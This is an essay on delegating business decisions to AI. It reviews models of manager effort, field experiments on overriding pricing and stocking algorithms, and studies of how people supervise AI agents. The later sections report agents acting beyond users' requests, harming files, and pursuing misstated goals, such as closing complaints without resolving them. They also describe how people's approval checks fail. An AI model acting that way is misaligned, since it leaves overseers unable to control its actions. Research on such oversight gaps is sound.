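Replacement AI is so capable that the manager's effort hardly matters. Augmentation AI is weaker, but it supports a well-aligned manager whose effort barely changes in response, so any improvement to the AI helps. Unreliable AI has authority but is deliberately made less capable than it could be, so that the manager keeps investigating in case the AI finds nothing. Antagonistic AI makes proposals that the manager dislikes, so that she works harder to find something better.

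The case for making an AI worse on purpose is weak in the worked example. As capability rises, the firm's payoff falls and then rises, so its best choice is either the most capable AI available or none. An antagonistic AI of capability 0.5, whose proposals earn the firm 0.8 and the manager nothing, would restore her full effort, but the firm would then earn 0.80, the same as it would earn without any AI. If the manager's own stake b were 0.6 instead of 1, the antagonistic AI would narrowly be the best choice, earning the firm 0.640, compared with 0.635 for the ordinary AI and 0.48 for none.

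### Can the firm pay for the missing effort?

Athey and colleagues leave pay out of their model. They also assume that the AI either finds the right answer or reports nothing. Real systems also propose wrong answers, so a manager has to decide whether to check a proposal that looks plausible.

A manager can sensibly accept an AI's answer without checking it, even if she is the better judge. Suppose a right answer is worth €10 to her and working it out costs her €1 of effort. If she would be right 92% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, doing the work herself gains her only €0.70 on average, which is less than the €1 it costs. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives this kind of overreliance from effort, without assuming any bias.

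Rewarding accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a check costs an employee €1 of effort and catches every error. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, the firm must pay €10 for each correct result to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the firm must pay €100, and it pays this on almost every case, since most results are correct without any check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more elaborate pay rules have the same problem if they depend only on observed accuracy. The pay needed to sustain effort still grows without limit as errors become rare.

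They propose planting errors and paying employees a bonus for catching them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a €20 bonus makes the €1 check worthwhile and costs the firm about €1 per case, however good the AI is. Employees must not be able to tell planted errors from real cases, and a firm that plants false orders must make sure none are sent.

### If people's habits change

The manager ignores overlap completely in one model and judges the AI's capability exactly in the other. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the team behind the information model, allows for partial awareness of overlap and for too little or too much trust in the AI.

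Low trust in the AI can protect a manager who double-counts evidence, because she gives the repeated evidence less weight. In a model of yes-or-no decisions, a weak AI harms a fully trusting manager when overlap exceeds 50%. If she gives the AI half the weight, it harms her only when overlap exceeds 75%. But low trust also wastes a strong AI's information, so the point at which the AI should decide alone comes sooner.

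Kong and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with an AI. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. With GPT-4o they reached 85%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b they reached about 80%, roughly the same as that model alone. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. The data rule out complete correlation neglect, but overlap was so low (7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama) that neglect would have done little harm anyway. The main problem in this experiment was too little trust. Both models are old, and answering test questions is very different from running a department.

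Professionals may give AI predictions too little weight and also neglect the overlap between those predictions and their own information. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment in which radiologists made both mistakes, and AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average.

People can adjust how much they rely on an AI if they find out when it was right. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers matched their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. The authors expected this to be harder without such feedback, and in business the feedback often arrives late or never.

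More accurate beliefs about the AI don't always help the firm. In the promotion example, suppose the AI's capability is 0.7 and the manager, who has authority, thinks it is only 0.3. She works harder than she would if she knew the truth, and the firm earns 0.785 instead of 0.765. Telling a manager how good the system is will help her weigh its advice, but it can also give her a reason to stop investigating for herself.

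### If the AI's goals differ from the firm's

The AI in the promotion example always proposes what is best for the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two reasons a real agent may not. A firm can't write down its objective completely, so an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close customers' complaints without resolving them. The agent may also rely on information the firm would have rejected, such as a claim on a seller's web page.

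When the choice of who decides is close, a small difference can change it. At a capability of 0.7, authority should pass from the AI to the manager if the AI's proposals earn the firm just 2% less than the best promotion, but at 0.9 the AI should keep its authority until the shortfall reaches about 13%.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar, more general conclusion. A firm that is willing to hand over decisions of every kind needs an AI whose goals match its own almost perfectly. For a particular kind of decision, the AI's greater accuracy can outweigh a moderate mismatch in goals, just as people use a financial adviser despite the fees. The AI's "reach" also matters, because it may face different choices from the manager. A purchasing agent that can compare 500 suppliers may find a better deal than a manager who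 knows five, even if its objective is slightly wrong. It may also enter negotiations that the manager would have avoided.

### If there is more than one decision

In the promotion example, the firm loses the effort that the manager saves, but a manager with many decisions to make can spend that effort on something else. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always raises total output, because she spends less time on each project and completes more of them. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort on each project too far, and over some range a larger AI lowers output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. The case against a better AI is therefore weaker when the manager has plenty of other useful work.

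A manager who leaves a task to the AI also loses skill over time, so involving her is partly a way to keep someone who can take over. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) finds that as the AI fails less often, she needs to be involved more to keep her skill, because she gets less practice working without it. A firm that judges her involvement only by this month's decisions will underestimate its value.

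In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely more on AI when it performs better than they do, and they lose skill as they rely on it, which can lead them to rely on it even more. Two equally able people can then reach different long-run outcomes because one started out relying on AI more. They reach the same outcome if the level of reliance stays fixed. A firm could therefore change the long-run outcome by requiring its managers to decide some cases themselves.

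The damage can extend beyond one manager if the AI learns from what people find out. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which less human effort reduces shared knowledge, which makes the AI's advice less reliable. In the model, knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

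When a firm makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, it can also revise how much authority it gives an AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting that authority continually as evidence about the AI arrives. But the manager's own decisions can prevent the firm from getting that evidence. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a supervisor who finds out whether the machine was right only when she goes ahead with an action, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether it would have been repaid. In the model, she may go on overruling the machine regularly without ever finding out which of them is better.

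## What happened when firms measured managers' overrides?

A firm can measure the effect of its managers' overrides by blocking some of them at random and comparing the outcomes. Retailers that did this got mixed results. Overrides reduced profit at a seller of car parts, reduced both stock and sales at a vending-machine company, and had no clear average effect on profit at Zalando. All three also found some overrides that helped. Most of the evidence concerns forecasting and pricing software rather than language models, and some of it is more than a decade old.

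### Did the overrides make money?

Zalando's weekly discounts take effect unless the manager of a product category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, overrides them. Managers can only lower a price. In a study published in March 2024, Huelden and colleagues found that overrides accounted for about 7% of prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

Zalando began with a pilot on the half of overrides it expected to do worst, based on its forecasts of the profit margin at each manager's price and at the algorithm's price. These overrides covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the overrides on a random half of the groups of similar products, without telling the category managers. Blocking them raised prices by about 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit on those products by 237%.

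A percentage this large can occur when the original profit is very small. Suppose some heavily discounted products bring in €10,000 in revenue but only €200 in profit. If blocking the discounts raises profit to €674, the increase is 237%, but the firm has gained only €474. Huelden and colleagues divide by the absolute value of the original profit, so a change from a €200 loss to a €274 profit also counts as a 237% increase.

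Such percentages can be misleading, as results within the pilot show. Blocking overrides raised profit by 144% for the products with the very worst overrides and by 477% for the rest, even though the rest gained 58% less money. With the overrides in place, one of these two groups was making a loss on average. The margin of error around the 477% includes zero.

The 15-day pilot was also too short to show the full cost of blocking a discount. Sales of the affected products fell by 65%, which left Zalando with more stock. Managers often cut prices because they expect to have too much left over, and the pilot didn't measure what the company eventually got for the unsold stock.

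The main experiment ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, Zalando blocked every override in the treated group. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Products | Effect of blocking on revenue | Effect on profit | 95% range for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole assortment | −4% | −4% | −9% to +2% |
| All products with an override | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
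| Worse half of overrides | −21% | +10% | −9% to +30% |
| Better half of overrides | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking the better half of the overrides clearly cost Zalando money. The average effect of blocking overrides on profit was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the overrides made no difference. In a simpler comparison in the paper's appendix, which doesn't adjust for earlier results, blocking all overrides reduced profit on the affected products by an estimated 30%, which was barely statistically significant.

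The worse half of the overrides in the main experiment corresponds to those Zalando tested in the pilot, but the estimated gain from blocking them was only 10%, and the true gain could have been zero. The pilot's small base may partly explain why its gain was larger. Either way, another company shouldn't expect to triple its profit on such products.

Zalando's 2023 and 2024 tests of its system for sales events are less informative about overrides. The new system replaced both the old algorithm and managers' manual changes to the old algorithm's discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the 6% gain in profit came from removing those changes. Birr and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.8% to 11% for the gain.

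The result was clearer at the car-parts retailer, where overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). The company's tool flagged slow-selling parts for removal from each store, and its buyers rejected more than half of these proposals, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and the tool's in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and lasted much longer than Zalando's, so the cost of keeping a part that nobody buys had more time to show up in the results.

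The newest of these experiments took place at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 workers to different rules for overriding the restocking system. Workers who could override it freely reduced stock by 1.95% compared with those who could not override it at all, but sales also fell by 1.19%. The workers had clearly removed some products that customers would have bought, though whether the reduction in stock was worth the lost sales depends on the profit from each sale and the cost of keeping stock.

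### What managers know that the software doesn't

The car-parts buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which were new to the market, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The overall result was negative because most parts were in the later stages.

If growth-stage parts brought in, say, 10% of profit, the buyers' overrides must have reduced profit on all other parts by about 9% for the overall loss to be 5.77%. Allowing overrides only for growth-stage parts would then have raised total profit by about 2.3%. The retailer could have done this with the same buyers and algorithm, as long as it could tell which parts were in the growth stage.

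The tool had little sales history for new parts, but the buyers could ask suppliers about them. Car dealers handle most repairs during a new car model's warranty period and get their parts from the original manufacturers, so the manufacturers know which parts are failing before an independent retailer sells any. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers constantly exchange such information. In the model described earlier, this means the information overlap is low for a new part and rises as the retailer accumulates its own sales records.

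Zhao and colleagues also found that the gains from well-chosen overrides were largest for growth-stage products and experienced workers. Zalando's category managers may have a similar advantage with fashion trends, which can change faster than the sales data does.

A study of stocking decisions at a US car-parts retailer suggests that managers recognise when to override a tool only slightly better than chance. The tool recommended which of nearly half a million parts each store should keep, when a typical store has room for about 25,000. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* (FM magazine, 2024) reports that managers overrode 48% of the recommendations for one category of product. In 38% of all cases, they overrode the tool when they probably shouldn't have, so only about a fifth of their overrides appear justified.

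The researchers nevertheless conclude that managers improved decisions about new products and products with volatile demand. But the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers override 48% of recommendations for old parts, for example, they override about 50% for new ones. So they intervened almost as often where they had little to add. The study is observational, so it can't show what would have happened to the same part without the override.

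Uncertain demand is a poor guide to when people can help. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, analysed demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People improved the AI's forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. This conflicts with the store-stocking result, though that study measured the quality of stocking decisions rather than the accuracy of forecasts. A manager can help with a volatile product if she knows why demand is about to jump, but otherwise she may just react to the latest random movement.

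Managers can also override the algorithm in the wrong cases. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field study of store managers' orders, describes a "compliance trap". The managers departed most from the recommended orders when the algorithm was precise, and complied more when it was imprecise and their own judgement was most valuable. This was probably because they felt able to manage without help when demand was steady, and accepted the algorithm's answer when the problem looked hard.

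A language model might take over some of the manager's role, because it can read a supplier's email about failing parts. Some models also improved on a formula's orders in the simulations described earlier. But none of the company experiments compared a manager's overrides with a language model's, and a model can't use a tip that a buyer heard in conversation and never wrote down.

### Old habits and heavy workloads

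Managers at the fashion chain Zara often overrode a pricing tool because they were still following the rule they had used before it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined their decisions between 2010 and 2013. The tool recommended weekly markdowns during clearance sales, and each country's manager made the final decision. Zara expected managers to follow the tool willingly because a 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and their pay was proportional to revenue.

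In the winter 2010 sale, country managers followed 61% of the tool's recommendations where Zara owned the stores and 46% in franchise countries. Typically, the tool recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median managers chose was about 20%.

The managers' old rule was to cut the price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. This clears the shelves but can reduce revenue. For example, if a shop could sell 60 of its last 100 dresses at €20 or all 100 at €10, it would earn €1,200 at the higher price and €1,000 at the lower one. The tool would recommend €20 and leave 40 dresses unsold, which looks like a failure to a manager watching the stock. In own-store countries, each additional week the stock was expected to last raised the chance of an override by about 0.9 percentage points and made the average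 departure from the recommended price about 11% larger.

Workload also affected how often managers overrode the tool, but in opposite directions for own-store and franchise managers. Zara's rules said that once two groups of products had the same price, they had to stay matched for the rest of the sale. A manager could therefore save herself a weekly decision by cutting the price of one group to match another. In own-store countries, one more price to set raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points, so a firm can't assume that busy managers will accept what the software proposes. The same increase made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to override, perhaps because they were content to leave a harder problem to the tool.

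Zara then tried to draw managers' attention away from stock. In summer 2011, it began showing them their clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at regular prices. This had no clear effect on how often they followed the tool. A year later, it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, which gave them something to compare the current figure with. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

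The franchise managers who had followed the tool least increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by about 5. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next. That doesn't explain the rise in average adherence, but another change at the franchises could, since Zara altered the screen for everyone at once rather than randomising. The study also measures how often managers followed the tool, not how much each override cost. The evidence for a financial benefit from following the tool comes mainly from the 2008 pilot.

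At Zalando, category managers have too many products to tailor each override to each market. The average category contains about 39,000 products. A manager who overrides a discount sets the same one in every country, whereas the algorithm can charge more for a coat in Sweden than in Italy. Pricing managers in each country accept or reject the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only the overall level of discounts.

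Salespeople can also lose money by being inconsistent. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied a US metals retailer whose salespeople priced each customer's order of aluminium or steel. They built a statistical model of each salesperson from her past quotes. The model calculated the price she would usually charge, given the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the customer, rather than the most profitable price.

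For eight working days, the company showed salespeople their own model's price for a random selection of more than 2,000 quotes, and they were free to ignore it. Profit was 11% higher on quotes where they saw the price, or about $11 more for each product requested. The model had less information than the salesperson, who might have learned on the phone that an order was urgent, but it didn't raise prices in the afternoon to make up for a bad morning. Eight days is too short to know whether the effect would last once the recommendations were no longer new.

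### Pressure from people with other interests

A manager may have useful information and still make a bad override because somebody with different interests wants it. In the store-stocking study, some stores belonged to the retailer and others to independent owners. Managers overrode the tool about equally often for both, but their overrides reduced the recommended stock 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent ones.

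The independent owners had to pay for the parts on their shelves, and managers reported that many owners saw the tool as a ploy to sell them more. Managers tended to give in to the owners, so these stores often lacked parts that would probably have sold. The researchers suggest changing the contracts, because training managers to forecast better would not solve this. One option they give is consignment, where the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. The retailer would then bear the cost of unsold stock, and the owner would have less reason to object to a full shelf.

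Good incentives don't guarantee good overrides either. Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose, but they still gave too much weight to stock. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* studied a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. It found that the managers didn't use this freedom for the first two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. The chain lost sales and revenue as a result.

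### Distrust of algorithms

Some managers override a system because they don't trust it, whether or not they have information it lacks. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, describe how people avoid algorithms that forecast better than they do, especially after seeing the algorithms make a mistake. People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

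Managers can distrust a system more when it is labelled "AI". Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers reacted more strongly to errors by AI systems than to errors by traditional ones, and made larger adjustments when the AI performed poorly. The size of an adjustment should depend on how poor the forecast is, not on whether the software is called AI.

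Zalando's category managers told researchers that they sometimes distrusted the pricing algorithm because they couldn't see how it reached its decisions. Nobody has measured how many of their overrides came from this distrust. A manager who rejects a price because she doesn't understand it may also have a good reason to reject it, such as a trend she has noticed, and the sales records won't show which reason led to the override.

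The right to override can help a firm get a tool accepted, even if the overrides do some harm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, participants competing in simulated markets were more likely to adopt a pricing algorithm when it only made recommendations than when they had to hand the decision over to it. Adoption fell over time in both cases, so the right to override did not secure lasting trust.

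This argument for overrides is strongest when managers can refuse to use the tool, as Zara's franchises could. It is weaker when execution is automated, as at Zalando, where the algorithm sets prices whether or not the category managers like it. Such a company can judge overrides mainly by their results.

### Screening and limiting overrides

A firm can have software screen overrides instead of allowing or forbidding them all. Huelden and colleagues propose that the software compare the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the one at the algorithm's price, the same measure used to sort overrides in Zalando's experiments. The software would block an override if the manager's price lowered the predicted margin by too much.

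In the earlier coat example, the forecast long-term profit was €500 lower with a 40% discount than with a 20% one, so a screen based on that forecast would block a manager's request for 40%. Suppose that for a jacket, the forecast profit is €300 higher with a 40% discount than with a 20% one, but a guardrail on weekly price changes limits the algorithm to 20%. If a manager independently asks for 40%, the screen would allow it.

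Huelden and colleagues think some overrides did so well because Zalando's guardrails against bad forecasts also stop the algorithm from acting on good ones. When an experienced manager wants the same deep discount that the forecast supports, the company has a better reason to exceed the limit than it would with either alone.

The drawback is that the screen is based on a forecast that lacks the manager's information. If a manager has noticed that a colour is going out of fashion and the sales data don't show it yet, the forecast will still predict good sales at full price, and the screen will block her discount. A firm could guard against this by letting a small random share of low-ranked overrides through and checking how they turn out. Managers might also stop looking for such information if they expect the software to reject it. Zalando's pilot could not test that, because the category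 managers didn't know about the pilot.

Software can also decide in advance who should handle a case. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer trained a program to predict, for each quote, whether the salesperson or her model would earn more. In simulations, letting the models price every quote earned 4.9% more than the salespeople did, and dividing the quotes between models and salespeople earned 7.8% more than the salespeople did. The program gave people the complicated orders, such as those with many items or special processing. These gains depend on an estimate of which prices customers would have accepted, so they are less certain than the 11% gain from the experiment. The simulations also can't show whether dividing the quotes would be better than giving salespeople advice.

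A simpler method is to limit how many overrides employees can make and let them choose which ones. In the vending-machine experiment, some workers could reduce the system's proposed stock for at most two products per machine. They cut stock by 1.28% without harming sales, while workers with unlimited overrides cut it by 1.95% and lost sales. Zhao and colleagues found that the limit led workers to choose better products to override. A worker who wants to cut five products, two for a specific reason and three on a hunch, will probably make the two cuts she has a reason for.

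The limit doesn't require predicting which overrides will work, so it can let through information that a screen would miss. It would do harm if the system failed badly, for example if a fault in the stock count led it to propose far too much of ten products. The worker would then need a separate way to report the fault and stop the order without using up her two overrides.

If employees depart from a system's proposals predictably, the firm can change the proposals. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* describes a packing system that recommends a box for each order. The system predicts which orders will confuse the packers and recommends a larger box for those from the start. The company may spend more on boxes, but it saves more by avoiding delays.

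## Do people who supervise automated decisions catch the errors?

Supervisors tend to catch errors they can see early and know how to fix, and to miss those that look like good work. The managers in the override experiments could look for decisions to change, but a supervisor has to notice the few wrong decisions among many right ones, often while doing other work.

### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

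The best evidence comes from an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard cases, many of them about payments. These workers handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

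Monitoring software escalated a chat from the agent to the worker if the customer's request went beyond what the agent could handle (a technical escalation) or if the customer's messages showed frustration or doubt (an emotional escalation). The worker could also take over on her own judgement while watching the chat. In either case, she finished the conversation herself.

On the standard chats, the agent and its supervisors were about 15% faster than workers alone, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so a small rise is quite possible.

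The supervising workers finished the chats they still handled themselves about 2% faster, and their ratings on these chats were 0.09 points higher. Wang and colleagues think the workers had more attention to spare because they switched away from these chats less often. But the workers spent only six seconds less away from each one, so this may not be the whole explanation. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the small gain on them offset the large loss on the rest. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly.

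To see where supervision worked, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that other workers had handled alone:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
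| Worker took over on her own judgement | 12% | +10% | −3 points, uncertain | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations here differ from those in the paper because the paper's percentages are logarithmic estimates that were not converted. For frustrated customers, the paper gives 40.8%, while the converted figure is 50%.

### Why workers could fix problems but not tempers

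In a technical escalation, the worker could handle problems that the agent couldn't, such as when a customer who had asked about a payment turned to a different problem. The software usually noticed a change of topic early, while the customer was still fairly calm. Taking over took extra time, but the customer ended up about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat.

The software noticed frustration much later, often after several useless exchanges. The workers also made less effort in these chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations, and took the initiative in 44% of the chats instead of about 57%. They showed as much empathy as in other chats but were less likely to ask useful questions or offer a specific solution. Wang and colleagues suggest the workers gave up on customers they thought they had already lost. Pay doesn't explain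 the difference, because both kinds of escalation paid the same.

The figures for frustrated customers probably make supervision look worse than it was. The study matched chats by how they began, not how they developed, so the comparison group includes many customers who stayed calm. Some customers who lost patience with the agent would have lost patience with a person too. Similarly, workers may have taken over chats that they expected to save, and Alibaba didn't randomise the timing, so their better results don't prove that acting early helped. The finding on technical problems is more reliable, because the agent's chats in that group had all run into difficulty and still ended as well as the comparison chats.

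More than half of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone, so frustrated customers were not the main reason for it. Customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, and Wang and colleagues attribute their low ratings to the agent's style of communication. A supervisor who watched for unsolved problems would have seen no reason to step in.

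### Why supervisors miss errors

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and also takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails (summarised in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). For example, a shop owner who has let software order her stock for two years may no longer know how much oat milk she sells before a public holiday.

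Supervisors may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. An insurance employee makes an error of commission if she pays a claim because the system wrongly recommended it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a fraud because the system didn't flag it.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work.

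Even an expert may stop checking for errors if she almost never finds any. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out". Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a version of this idea in 2022 by giving professional recruiters a more or less accurate AI to help them assess job applications. Those with the more accurate AI made less effort and judged the applications less accurately. This fits the model described earlier, in which a manager investigates less as her AI improves.

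Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a related problem in another Alibaba experiment, where the AI only proposed messages that workers could send, edit or ignore. Ratings rose on average but fell for the workers whose ratings had been highest, and more of those workers' customers came back with the same problem. When these workers used the AI, they spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly. They may have been following conversations less closely than before.

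A supervisor of AI agents may not have the information she needs to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval didn't show what the action would do. A request to run "setup.py", for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a supervisor may need information beyond the action itself to judge it. For example, an employee who approves a €900 payment can't tell from the request that the agent has already made five other payments to the same supplier.

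Time pressure makes this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Dissanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that software practitioners supervised agents more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. One interviewee said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early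 in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. But low stakes don't easily explain why they became less careful as the session went on, because the stakes stayed the same.

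People without a software background also approve many actions they didn't ask for, even when the approval request describes the action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to review every action approved 40% of these seven. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of the seven, so the shorter list didn't make them stricter.

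A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They set 81% of these rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, which makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Among people who reviewed every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 35% let it read private messages.

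### What people do catch

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A user knows what she wants the program to do, while the agent has to infer it, so she can judge a plan without understanding every command. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A low number of refusals may therefore mean that people are supervising differently.

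People can also notice things that software isn't looking for. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person caught only 12% to 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. But the person could check whether the results made physical sense, while the agents often found problems by reading code and logs. Likewise, the shop owner in the earlier example of the faulty stock count could see that the shelf was half full.

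Dissanayake and colleagues tested how much the visibility of a failure matters. They asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In others, the code contained a defect that the check missed. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

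Participants easily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but it was often the wrong check. For instance, running the example supplied with the task would not reveal the problem with refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, participants rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

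A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success can restore too much trust.

### Which designs improve detection?

Explanations help people catch errors when they make the answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If an agent recommends the cheapest of three suppliers, a manager can check the choice in seconds from a list of their quotes. She can't check a paragraph on why a loan applicant seems risky as quickly, because she would have to assess the application herself.

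A clearer account of what an agent did can give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier test, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items in a food order when the basket contained two.

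Forcing people to pause, usually by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, has had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment with 199 participants in which such measures reduced overreliance where explanations had failed. However, *AI Watchdog* reports that three such measures failed among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Pauses also take time, so they suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

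Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with medical decisions that telling people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. It is less clear whether warnings keep working with repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

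Another approach is to show people fewer cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which an AI monitor passed only suspicious cases to a person, which increased detection by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. But the person also has to be able to see what is wrong with those cases. Members of Yan's second group approved almost half of the overreaching actions that the AI reviewer had flagged for them.

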